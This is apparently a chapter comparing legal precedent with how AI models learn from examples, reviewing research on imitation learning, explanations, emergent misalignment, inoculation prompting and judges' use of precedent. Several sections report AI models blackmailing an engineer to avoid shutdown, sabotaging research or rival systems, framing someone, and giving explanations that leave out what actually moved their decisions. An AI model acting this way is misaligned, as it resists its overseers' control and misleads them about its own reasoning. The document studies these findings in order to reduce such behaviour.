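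Looking at something is only weak evidence of relying on it. Banayeeanzade and colleagues admit that experts get distracted, and that their method isn't designed for the copycat problem, in which the misleading information lies in the sequence of frames. Judges likewise mention facts that played no part in the decision. A lawyer who counted how often each fact appears in a judgment would learn something about which facts mattered, but not enough to rely on.

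### What a court can do instead

The methods differ mainly in what they require of their users. The last two rows show the closest equivalents that courts have.

| Method | What someone must be able to name or separate | What the expert must do | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Haan and colleagues, with expert queries | Every feature | Answer selected questions | Some runs, to find the questions |
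| De Haan and colleagues, with reward | Every feature | Nothing more | Tens of runs, some of them bad |
| Ross and colleagues | Nothing | Correct the learner wherever it goes | Repeated runs, some of them bad |
| Pfrommer and colleagues | Every feature | Demonstrate from assigned starting points | None for the finished policy |
| Dai and colleagues | The relevant objects | Tag and describe them | None |
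| Banayeeanzade and colleagues | Nothing | Work in front of an eye tracker | None |
| A hypothetical put to a lawyer | The fact to change | Nothing, since the lawyer answers | None |
| A new dispute | Nothing | Decide it | A real injury or loss |

A court can't rerun *Donoghue* with a clear glass bottle, but judges often change one fact during oral argument and ask the lawyer whether the result would change too. In March 2009 the US Supreme Court heard *Citizens United v. FEC*, which concerned a film attacking Hillary Clinton and a law that stopped corporations from paying for certain broadcasts about candidates shortly before an election. Justice Alito asked whether the Constitution would allow the same restriction on a book, and the government's lawyer answered that it would. The Court ordered a second argument. In September Elena Kagan, then the government's chief advocate, told the justices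 that the government's answer had changed, and the government went on to lose the case.

Alito's question worked like an intervention because it changed only the medium. It was a good test of the government's proposed rule. It is less useful for finding out what an earlier court decided, because the person answering did not make that decision and wants to win, which can change the answer, as it did between the March and September arguments.

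New disputes are closer to DAgger. People act on their own reading of a precedent, some of them end up in court, and a higher court corrects the reading, as the Supreme Court did in *Boyle*. But the disputes seldom differ from the precedent in just one fact. *Grant* differed from its precedent in the product, the packaging and the injury, so a defeat for Grant would not have shown which difference was responsible. The highest courts can reduce this problem because they choose most of their appeals and can wait for one that isolates the point, but lower courts have to hear most of the cases brought to them.

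Judges could provide the missing answers by stating in their judgments how they would decide some neighbouring cases. An engineer would welcome such answers from an expert, but under the necessity test a judge's answers would be dicta. In *Grant*, the Privy Council left the limits of its rule for later cases. Chief Justice Marshall's distrust of dicta has a parallel in DAgger, where a person gives commands to a car that isn't obeying them and so never sees what those commands would have done.

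## Whether stated reasons change what a learner takes from examples

The robot arm that followed the camera angle needed extra recordings before it mostly followed the instruction instead. Explaining during training that the instruction was what counted might have had the same effect.

### Picking the odd one out

Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, tested this idea on agents, programs that learn by trial and error from rewards. Each agent moved around a simulated room with four objects and earned a reward for picking the odd one out. During training, one object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so three rules fitted every reward. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and another a unique texture, while the fourth had no unique feature. The agent's choice showed which rule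 it had learned.

Agents that learned from rewards alone tended to choose by colour, the easiest feature. Other agents received the same rewards but also had to predict short explanations. Each agent's explanations mentioned only colour, only shape or only texture. In the test, these agents chose by the feature in their explanations more than 85 percent of the time.

The explanations replaced the varied examples that the agents would otherwise have needed. But the agents started with no language and had to learn the words through many repetitions of similar sentences. A network must pick out shapes to predict the word "triangle", and it can then easily use shape to make choices too. The explanations therefore worked rather like the tags that Dai and colleagues' teachers stuck on a coffee cup. The explanations didn't help when Lampinen and colleagues supplied them as input instead of having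 the agent predict them. In related tasks, irrelevant explanations chosen at random didn't help either, so the agents were not gaining merely from having more to predict.

In a harder task, the agents had a magic wand that could change one object's colour, shape or texture. Only one of these features earned rewards in each episode, and the agent had three trials to find out which before a fourth trial worth ten times as much. Agents without explanations never learned to do this. Agents given explanations learned to run their own interventions, changing a feature to see whether the reward followed, and to apply the result in the fourth trial.

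### Resisting temptation with and without reasons

A language model already knows what words mean, so it might learn from the content of a reason as well as from predicting its wording. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to use learning from reasons to train such behaviour out of its own models. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 percent of the time on average across three scenarios, which gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

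The researchers began with plain demonstrations. They generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant could reach its goal by unethical means, such as sabotaging a rival AI system. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted and fine-tuned the model on them, meaning they trained the existing model a little further. Misconduct fell only to 15 percent, even though every transcript showed the right decision in a situation much like the test.

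They then gave the model that wrote the responses extra instructions to think carefully about the role of AI, oppose deception, object openly to unjust rules and leave final decisions to humans. The researchers deleted these instructions before training, so the model being trained saw only the responses. The new responses were more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation, and training on the best set cut misconduct to about 3 percent.

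The most surprising result came from conversations in which the user has the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defences do more without human approval, and asks how far to raise the limit. The assistant declines to name a number, says that the decision belongs with the operators, executives and perhaps regulators, and asks what caused an earlier blackout. The assistant faces no threat of being shut down and has nothing to sabotage. Yet 3 million tokens (word fragments) of such advice did as well as 85 million tokens of examples in which the assistant resists temptation.

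| Training data | Misconduct |
|---|---|
| No further training | 22% |
| Resisted temptations, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Resisted temptations with more ethical reasoning, 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewriting | 19% |

The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated test of misbehaviour than the models trained on temptations, which is good evidence that it had learned more than how to pass three scenarios. Anthropic's released models fit the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on the temptations and almost stopped blackmailing people, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not train on the temptations.

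It is harder to say whether the reasons caused the difference. The comparison between 15 and 3 percent used the same starting model, the same kind of scenarios and the same basic decision to resist. Kutasov and colleagues also repeated some of the measurements with every set cut to 8,000 transcripts and got similar results, so the number of examples does not explain the difference. Private reasoning does not explain it either, because they had switched it off and the stated reasoning was part of the visible response.

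But the extra instructions changed the whole response. In a sample written under them, the assistant plans to document the problem, tell people that the evaluation criterion is flawed, and go through proper channels. In a sample written without them, the assistant also refuses to commit sabotage, and it explains that sabotage would compromise its integrity. So both sets contained reasons, and the better set also showed more good conduct. A model could have learned to be open and defer to humans just by copying what the assistant did.

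The rewriting step raises the same doubt. Claude first wrote the advice under instructions to follow Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should think and behave. Another copy of Claude then rewrote it with the relevant section of the constitution provided. Without the rewriting, misconduct was 19 percent, barely better than with no training at all. But the first drafts were already advice about ethical dilemmas, written under the constitution, so they very probably gave reasons too. Giving reasons was evidently not enough. The rewriting may have improved the reasons, the advice itself or only the prose, and the experiment doesn't show which.

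Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrations alone, and that combining the two works best. Their results are consistent with that conclusion, but equally consistent with the simpler claim that better-written examples teach more.

### The same output in a different context

Other experiments keep the responses fixed and change the request. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on programming tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. The models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. They also trained models on the same insecure code, but with users requesting it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. Those models did not become broadly misaligned.

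A lawyer would say that the assistant did the same thing in both cases but the material facts differed. In one it betrayed a user, and in the other it helped a teacher. The request is a fact about the situation rather than the assistant's stated reason, but it changes which reason best explains the code.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that the benign request had not completely removed the bad lesson. GPT-4.1 models trained on the classroom version gave almost no misaligned answers when asked the usual test questions plainly. When the same questions appeared inside a note about preparing class materials "for legitimate purposes only", 7.1 percent of answers were misaligned on average. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers either way. The effect also depended on the model. After the same classroom training, GPT-4o gave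 misaligned answers only 0.3 percent of the time.

Two papers of October 2025 turned the idea into a technique called inoculation prompting. Engineers train the model with an added instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave the instruction out when the model is in use. In Tan, Woodruff and colleagues' *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), the training data were answers to maths questions, all in Spanish and capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught GPT-4.1 both habits. With the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" added during training, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

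Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tried the technique on a shortcut much like the brake light. They trained a model to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4 on data where reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored lower. They reversed the pattern in the test, so a model that relied on ambiance did badly. Adding a sentence during training that said reviews in the ambiance category have higher scores recovered most of the lost accuracy. A sentence about food or shoe size helped much less.

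Here the engineer states the incidental feature instead of the real reason. This is like telling the driving model that the driver in these recordings brakes whenever the light is on, then leaving that statement out when the model drives on the road.

Tan and colleagues suggest that this works because the instruction makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising, so training has less to change. Some invented numbers show how much less. Suppose the model has to choose between Spanish and English, $p$ is its probability of choosing Spanish, and $z$ is the score that determines that probability, so that

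$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Each Spanish example then pushes $z$ up in proportion to $1-p$. If $p$ is 0.001 without the instruction, the push is 0.999. If the instruction raises $p$ to 0.95, the push is 0.05, about a twentieth as strong. The instruction doesn't change the probability of the capitals, so the model still learns them.

The content of the instruction matters. An instruction that said only that users often ask for code did not reduce emergent misalignment, but one of similar length and wording that disclosed subtle errors in the code did. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, relevant instructions also reduced misalignment more than placebos did, and the strongest cut it from about 7 percent to 0.3 percent or less.

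Part of the benefit, however, comes from having any fixed text in training that is missing later. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) studied seven setups and found that researchers can misread their results if they don't control for the text's removal. Even an arbitrary instruction can make what the model learns depend on that instruction being present, and can suppress behaviour the engineer wanted to keep. Rewording the instruction from one example to the next was a simple and effective way to reduce the problem.

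Inoculation can have alarming side effects. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, along with 3,000 harmless examples. When they asked the model its name in the format of those 90 questions, it said it was Hitler 31 percent of the time. Training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" nearly eliminated this when they tested the model without the instruction, but raised the rate to almost 100 percent when they tested with it. Some of the models also claimed to be Hitler when told never to adopt unexpected characters. These models seem to have learned to respond to the instruction's wording, since a model that had understood it as an explanation of the 90 answers should not react the same way to its opposite.

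The technique is also sensitive to wording. Wichers and colleagues wanted to teach a model arithmetic from conversations in which the user was always right, without also teaching it to agree with everything. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy*, which used a rebuilt version of this test, reports that inoculation rarely led models to correct a user's mistake. An engineer also has to know the unwanted behaviour in advance, just as Wen and colleagues had to know that their robots were copying past actions.

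In a June 2026 follow-up, *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues used trained weights instead of written instructions. They first trained a small set of add-on weights, called an adapter, to produce only the unwanted behaviour. They then attached it to the model and froze it while a second adapter learned from the mixed data, and removed it afterwards. The first adapter already supplied the unwanted behaviour, which reduced the pressure on the second to learn it. Across nine setups, the basic version suppressed unwanted behaviour better on average than instructions did, though the margins of error were wide and the model kept less of what it was supposed to learn. It also left far fewer hidden triggers. An adapter with random weights had almost no effect.

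An adapter can inoculate a model without containing any explanation, so inoculation does not depend on the model understanding why the examples look as they do. It works whenever something else in training already accounts for the unwanted behaviour. A stated reason can do this, but inoculation's success is only weak evidence that models follow reasons.

### Lessons that come out too broad

Google DeepMind ran into a different problem in 2026 while trying to give its model Gemini 3 Flash a set of good traits, including knowing when to act and when to check with the user. The researchers generated conversations in which the user's question was too vague and the model sensibly asked for clarification. After training on them, the model asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

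Suppose a learner sees 500 examples, each of which reasonably responds to a vague question by asking for clarification. The rules "ask when the question is vague" and "always ask" both fit every example, and "always ask" is simpler. Another 500 vague questions would not distinguish the two rules, but fifty clear questions with direct answers would, because "always ask" would get all fifty wrong. Courts also need cases that go the other way, since a court that had only seen consumers win would have no evidence of where a manufacturer's duty ends.

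Google DeepMind concludes that too much data of the form "if X then Y" teaches a model to "always do Y". The researchers found that mixing in ordinary training conversations helped, since these cover many requests unrelated to the traits. They also had a language model read batches of the examples and list recurring patterns, then counted how common each pattern was across a larger sample.

The researchers could not tell from the count which patterns mattered. Many of the example answers opened by validating the user's feelings, and the researchers suspected that this made the model too willing to confirm a deluded user's beliefs. They removed those examples and retrained the model. Such openings fell from 26 to 20 percent of its answers, but the model confirmed delusions about as often as before.

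A model given examples on both sides of a line may still draw it in the wrong place. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes in which the fish dishes contained poison and all the others were safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions. But when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, it gave misaligned answers 4.3 percent of the time, and when asked about being bored on a fishing trip, it did so 8.7 percent of the time. The model had learned from the safe recipes that the bad behaviour had a limit, but it placed that limit around the sea rather than around fish recipes. Montrose had found the same difficulty in *Donoghue*, where the snail could be an example of several kinds of thing.

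A stated reason might have helped in both cases. If every request for clarification had explained what was missing from the question, the model would have had nothing missing to name in "1+1". Google DeepMind did not test this directly, but its most successful description of the traits also included guidance on when not to follow them and how to trade one off against another, which the researchers suspect mattered.

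### Reciting a principle and acting on it

A model may be able to state a principle without following it. Google DeepMind trained its models on invented blog posts, emails and research papers that described Gemini as having the desired traits, in a stage called midtraining, which comes between the initial training on vast amounts of text and the later training on conversations. The early midtrained models got better at listing the traits when asked about important values, but did not reliably show them in conversation. Later versions improved on most of the behavioural tests, after weeks of work in which midtraining often damaged the model's other abilities.

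OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a mostly negative result. The researchers made three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini. They trained one on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behaved well and another on the same number about AI systems that behaved badly, while the third skipped this stage. All three then had the same training in mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks.

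On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the versions ranked in the expected order, though the differences were small. On more realistic conversations, the first two versions scored about the same on most tests, and the version trained on bad behaviour did better on one. Both did at least as well as the version with no such documents. When the models worked as agents on longer tasks, the three versions showed no consistent difference. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped mainly by raising the subject of AI behaviour, whatever the AI in the story did.

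The documents did include the AI's reasons for avoiding the alternative. But the test differed from Anthropic's in several ways that could explain the result. The stories were about AI systems in general and did not describe the model's own principles. No demonstrations of good conduct followed them. The later training had nothing to do with safety, because the researchers wanted to see the effect of the documents alone.

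Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution together with stories of AI systems behaving well, which cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. In a separate run, the benefits of such documents lasted through further training that rewarded harmless behaviour, and so pushed the model in the same direction as the documents. Training on mathematics and programming does not push the model in that direction, and OpenAI found that the amount of this later training affected the results more than the choice of documents did. A model may retain what it learns from reasons only if later training gives it some occasion to apply those lessons.

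### Separating reasons from better writing

The clearest evidence that reasons can steer a language model comes from a toy experiment about cheese. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) wrote conversations in which an assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. Someone with these preferences might like affordable things, American things, or just those cheeses. The researchers midtrained one copy of a Llama model on documents that explained the preferences by affordability and another on documents that explained them by attachment to America, then fine-tuned both on the same cheese conversations.

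The first copy came to prefer affordable options in art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The examples were identical, so the quality of their writing can't explain the difference.

Li and colleagues tested whether the documents alone had taught the values by giving other copies of the model the same documents but ordinary instruction training instead of the cheese conversations. Those copies applied the values to new subjects less well, so the examples and the explanation both contributed. The explanation, though, was less like the reasons in a judgment than like a textbook read before any cases.

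The researchers also tested the method on the kind of misconduct that worried Anthropic. The documents explained principles about self-preservation, and the examples were simple conversations that followed those principles. Using both lowered the misconduct rate from 54 to 7 percent in one model and from 68 to 5 percent in another. Without the documents, examples that included written-out reasoning lowered the rates to 14 and 48 percent. This gap closed in the first model with up to 80,000 examples, so the documents may mainly reduce the number of examples needed.

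Another of their comparisons bears on the old dispute about whether precedents are rules or reasons. They wrote three versions of a document with the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second also explained the values behind each rule, and the third instead added many detailed subrules to match the second's length. They also matched the amount of training text. Both the explanations and the subrules reduced misconduct.

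The explanations did better than the subrules at reducing one fault, in which models sometimes reinterpreted their own safety rules to justify a harmful act. In one model, the rate fell from 20 percent with the bare rules to 12 percent with subrules and 2 percent with explanations. In the other, it fell from 6 percent to 2 percent and zero. Since the documents with subrules and explanations were the same length, this is better evidence that reasons matter than the comparisons in *Teaching Claude Why*. But explaining why a rule deserves respect also amounts to an instruction not to twist it, and the subrules may not include that instruction.

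A decisive experiment would combine the identical examples of the cheese study with the realistic temptations that Kutasov and colleagues used. It would use a few thousand scenarios in which an assistant could secretly alter a rival system's records. In every transcript, the assistant would decline in the same words and take the same next steps, and only a short passage of reasoning would differ. For one group of models, the assistant would say that altering the records would deceive the people it works for, and for another, that those people would probably find out. A third group would get reasons taken from unrelated transcripts, and a fourth would get none.

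The same model would have to write and revise all the passages at the same length, and readers unaware of the study's purpose would have to judge them equally clear and persuasive. The test would then give each model a chance to alter records when it was certain that nobody could ever find out.

If stated reasons affect how models generalize, the models trained with deception as the reason should still refuse, and many of those trained with the risk of discovery as the reason should not. Similarly, under the reason model of precedent, courts may treat a later case differently depending on which reason an earlier court gave for the same result. If the quality of the writing matters instead, the first two groups of models should refuse about equally often. If they do no better than the models trained with unrelated reasons, even a relevant reason has added nothing to the example.

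## Whether later deciders follow facts, outcomes or reasons

The four legal views are about what a later court ought to take from a precedent. Researchers have also tried to find out what later deciders actually take from one, by studying thousands of real judgments and by running experiments on judges and language models.

### Facts and arguments at Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights decides whether states have violated the Articles of the European Convention on Human Rights. It has no formal doctrine of binding precedent, but in practice it treats its earlier decisions much as a common-law court would. Its judgments present the facts and the legal arguments under separate headings. Valvoda, Pimentel and colleagues (2021) used this layout in *What About the Precedent* to compare Goodhart's view with Lord Halsbury's. They interpret Halsbury's view as being that the judge's arguments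 bind.

They trained a language model to predict which Articles the Court would find violated. One version saw only the facts of the new case. Another also saw the outcomes and facts of the precedents that the new judgment cited, and a third saw the outcomes and arguments of those precedents. If $O$ is the new outcome, $F$ the new facts and $P$ whatever the model sees of the precedents, then the information that the precedents add is

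$$MI(O;P \mid F) = H(O \mid F) - H(O \mid P, F),$$

where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about the outcome. To estimate $H$, they took the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual outcome, averaged these over 982 test cases, and reversed the sign. The unit is the nat.

With the new facts alone, the uncertainty was 2.99 nats. The precedents' facts reduced it by 0.18 nats, or 6 percent, and their arguments reduced it by 0.31 nats, or 10 percent. (The abstract gives 0.38 for the arguments, which doesn't match the results.) In terms of probability, the model typically gave the exact list of violated Articles a 5.0 percent chance from the new facts alone, 6.0 percent with the precedents' facts and 6.9 percent with their arguments.

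The arguments therefore added about 70 percent more information than the facts, but this figure may overstate how much the Court follows reasons. The arguments name Convention Articles and the facts do not, so the arguments may have helped the model by showing which Articles were in dispute. The precedents were also those cited in the new judgment. A court that has already decided to find a violation may choose its citations to match, so a precedent can predict the outcome without having influenced it.

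The model also received very little of the precedents' text. Valvoda and colleagues cut the new facts to 512 tokens and allowed another 512, a few hundred words, for the precedents, although a case in their collection cites about ten others on average.

For some Articles, the precedents' facts removed more of the uncertainty than their arguments did. On the right to life (Article 2), facts removed 22 percent and arguments 15 percent. Facts also removed more on forced labour, freedom of religion and freedom of assembly. On torture (Article 3), however, facts removed 10 percent and arguments 17 percent. Valvoda and colleagues suggest that judges fall back on similar facts when a legal concept is too vague to yield a clear test. They proposed this after seeing the results, and there were too few cases on each Article to test the differences properly.

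A model can predict outcomes well without relying on the precedents that judges rely on. Valvoda and Cotterell (2024), in *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models*, tested models that predicted Strasbourg outcomes from facts alone, treating the training cases as the models' precedents. They estimated how much each prediction would change if one training case counted slightly more, then compared these estimates with a list of the cases the judges had cited and a much longer list of every earlier case about the same Articles.

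The highest correlation, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.18 and came from the longer list. For the cases that judges had cited, no correlation exceeded 0.013, although judges cite so few of the available cases that even perfect agreement would give a low figure. For precedents with a different outcome, which the judges had presumably distinguished, the highest was 0.02. The most accurate model had an overall correlation of 0.085 and the least accurate 0.137, so better predictions did not mean more judge-like use of precedent. De Haan and colleagues found the same problem in Pong, where the policy that was better at predicting the expert was worse at playing the game.

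Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, found a similar mismatch within single cases. They extracted the passages that most affected a model's prediction that the Court would find a violation. By the usual measures, these passages drove the predictions, but they differed substantially from those that legal experts considered important. The expert comparison covered only ten cases.

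### A general's appeal

Citations show which precedents judges choose to mention. To find out what moves their decisions, a researcher has to intervene.

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 31 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal. The case came from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a general of aiding war crimes by supplying an allied army that he knew was committing them. The only legal question was whether the general was guilty if he had not "specifically directed" his help at the crimes.

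Each judge received one of two real precedents. One rejected the requirement of specific direction, which favoured upholding the conviction, and the other included it in a definition of aiding and abetting. Neither precedent settled the appeal. In *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019) explain that the definition was obiter. A judge could distinguish the first precedent because its defendant belonged to the same organization as the people who committed the crimes.

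Each judge also received one of two invented defendants: a Croat who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or a Serb nationalist who ridiculed the tribunal. These later attitudes should not have affected whether the defendants were guilty. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the two defendants' convictions differed by 45 percent. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. In their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent, other legal points and policy, but never the defendant's character.

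Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, ran a regression on the same data and found that judges were 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the nationalist's conviction. With so few judges, the true gap could be anywhere from 8 to 61 points. Posner and Saran also note that a judge might see remorse as evidence of the general's intent during the war, which would make it legally relevant. But no judge gave that as a reason. Three judges reversed the conviction after giving reasons for upholding it.

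Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020), in *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, extended the experiment to 299 judges in seven countries, including the Americans. Some judges outside the United States received a much stronger precedent, the tribunal's real decision to acquit in this same case, with the names disguised. They upheld the conviction only six percentage points less often than judges who saw the precedent for conviction. The defendant's character made a nine-point difference. Either difference could be due to chance, but the researchers could rule out an effect of precedent much larger than that of the defendant's character. Among judges who mentioned the precedent in their reasons, its effect was eleven points, which could also be due to chance.

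The results differed in China, where the Supreme People's Court forbids judges to cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, apart from a small official selection. Of the ten Chinese judges who received the disguised acquittal, only four upheld the conviction, compared with 32 of the 38 who received a weaker precedent. Only 14 of the 48 judges mentioned the precedent in their reasons, and excluding those 14 hardly changed its effect. Liu and colleagues call this the exact opposite of the American result, since the American judges cited precedent without being detectably influenced by it. The result is weak evidence about China, because only ten judges received the disguised acquittal and China was one of seven countries in the larger study.

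Sympathy may not be a general explanation either. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) had 61 federal judges decide a car accident case. They found at best weak evidence that the law affected the decisions, and no evidence that sympathy did.

Precedents can still constrain judges. Spamann and colleagues give the example of *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015), in which the US Supreme Court recognized a right to same-sex marriage. Every American court has followed it since, including courts that had previously ruled the other way. But *Obergefell* is clear about what it requires, and a lower court that defied it could expect to be reversed. The judges in the experiment faced no review by a higher court. Most had precedents that left room for argument, like the hundred or more cases that *Obergefell* cites, none of which was directly on point.

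A judge's description of a precedent may also come from another source, such as Wikipedia. For *A Randomized Field Experiment on Wikipedia's Influence on Judges' Legal Reasoning* (2022), law students wrote Wikipedia articles about decided cases. The articles led judges to cite those cases more often and to discuss them in terms similar to the students'.

### The same appeal before GPT

Posner and Saran gave the general's appeal to OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o 100 times, 25 for each combination of precedent and defendant. The trial judgment and the precedent were too long for the model, so they gave it summaries. It upheld the conviction 22 percentage points less often when the precedent favoured reversal, and the defendant's character made no detectable difference. In both respects it behaved less like the judges than like the 91 law students tested on the same appeal in *Can Law Students Replace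 Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024).

GPT-4o cited precedent in 99 percent of its explanations, compared with 61 percent for the judges and 63 percent for the students. Precedent did affect its decisions, so on these figures alone, its explanations look accurate.

Two changes to the instructions make that harder to believe. In one, Posner and Saran told the model that real judges respond to sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account. Sympathy still had no detectable effect, but the effect of precedent disappeared, even though the model still cited precedent in 89 percent of its explanations. In the other, they asked the model to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar would. It then agreed with the conviction more often when the defendant was sympathetic, the opposite of what the judges did, but never mentioned sympathy in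 its explanations.

| Who decided the appeal | Did precedent detectably affect decisions? | Mentioned precedent |
|---|---|---|
| US judges | No | 61% |
| Chinese judges | Yes, when it was strong | 29% |
| US law students | Yes | 63% |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 99% |
| GPT-4o, told to consider sympathy | No | 89% |

The US judges and the students mentioned precedent almost equally often, although it had a detectable effect only on the students.

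Posner and Saran repeated the test on several newer models, nearly all of which followed precedent. Some of these models also responded to the defendant's character, though not always in the same direction. Posner and Saran suspect that GPT-4o missed the cues about character because it had worked from summaries, but it had received in full the statement of facts and the lawyers' briefs, which contained those cues.

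### Recorded outcomes and the facts of past cases

Companies can also use language models to decide refund or insurance claims, and show the model similar past decisions alongside the written policy. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of a past case's facts from that of its recorded outcome by changing one and keeping the other fixed.

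In one of their examples, a guest asks Airbnb for a refund because the hot water in a rented apartment runs out after ten minutes. The policy covers advertised amenities that don't work, but not minor inconveniences. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the model they tested most, approved the request in three of six attempts. They then added three weaker claims to the prompt, including one from guests who had used up the hot water by leaving a tap running for an hour. The model approved the new request in none of six attempts when those claims were recorded as denied, and in all six when they were recorded as approved.

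They repeated this with 65 borderline requests under nine published policies. Without past cases, DeepSeek approved 51.5 percent of the time. The table gives its approval rates when the prompt included three past claims that were clearly stronger or clearly weaker under the policy.

| Recorded outcome of the past claims | Stronger past claims | Weaker past claims |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 40.0% | 76.7% |
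| Not shown | 34.6% | 58.5% |
| Denied | 6.4% | 32.1% |

Changing the recorded outcomes from denied to approved raised approvals by 33.6 points in one column and 44.6 in the other, an average of 39.1. Stronger facts in the past claims had the opposite effect, lowering approvals by about 24 points compared with weaker facts when no outcomes were shown.

The highest and lowest figures occur where they would under the result model of precedent, under which a new claim should succeed if a weaker one succeeded and fail if a stronger one failed. But DeepSeek probably wasn't reasoning this way, because the facts still affected its decisions when there were no outcomes to follow. Yao and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek may use a strong past claim to identify what the new one lacks, or that strong claims may raise its standard for approval. Their data could not distinguish between these explanations.

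Yao and colleagues tested six other models on the same requests, using two sets of past cases. The cases in the second set differed from the new request only on the point that made it borderline. The table gives the change in approvals, in percentage points, for each set.

| Model | Outcomes recorded as approved instead of denied | Stronger instead of weaker facts, no outcomes shown |
|---|---|---|
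| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1, +51.9 | −23.8, −12.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2, +31.3 | −22.1, −13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0, +23.1 | −27.2, −31.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4, −3.6 | −19.0, −40.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3, +36.4 | −19.5, −30.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8, +2.3 | −12.8, −25.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1, −7.9 | −27.2, −41.0 |

DeepSeek, Haiku, Sonnet and Luna followed the recorded outcomes. Opus and Terra showed no detectable overall effect, and Sol moved slightly away from the outcomes in the second set. Recording the second set as approved raised Opus's approvals for 11 requests and lowered them for 20, and these changes partly offset each other in its average. Every model was instructed to decide by the written policy, so ignoring the outcomes was consistent with the instructions.

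All six Claude and GPT models responded to the facts of past cases, but this did not necessarily improve their decisions. Sol agreed with the consensus of three human reviewers 94.9 percent of the time when the prompt included no past cases. It agreed less often when the prompt included past cases without their outcomes, whether those cases were stronger or weaker.

Instructions only partly removed DeepSeek's reliance on past outcomes. Telling it not to rely on past decisions reduced their effect from 39.0 to 29.1 points, and warning it that some might be wrong reduced the effect to 21.8. When a keyword search chose the past cases from a database, reversing every recorded outcome moved DeepSeek's decisions 24.9 points towards the false outcomes. The effect was only 6.3 points, which could be chance, when the past cases closely resembled a request other than the one being decided under the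 same policy. DeepSeek therefore did not simply copy any decision it saw.

DeepSeek also gave a one-sentence reason for each decision. In the hot-water example, when the past cases were weaker claims recorded as approved, it wrote that hot water was a "special amenity that does not function". When they were stronger claims without outcomes, it called the same problem "a minor inconvenience". Both reasons come from the policy and neither refers to the past cases, even though only the past cases differed. Yao and colleagues print just one reason from each set of six decisions, so the example doesn't show how often this happens.

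### Asking a model what moved it

A researcher could use a version of the hot-water test to check a model's explanations of its own behaviour. The researcher adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If removing the hint changes the model's answer, an accurate explanation of the original answer should mention the hint. Miles Turpin and colleagues reported in 2023 that models rarely mention such influences.

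Training on the results of many prompt edits made two Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, better at predicting whether removing a hint would change their answer. But when researchers asked the models why they had chosen an answer, only the larger one had improved noticeably. This open question is more useful because a user usually doesn't know which influence to ask about. In one case, Google's Gemma model kept misreading a simple piece of code because two of its variables had the misleading names "max" and "min". Renaming them "a" and "b" almost eliminated the mistake.

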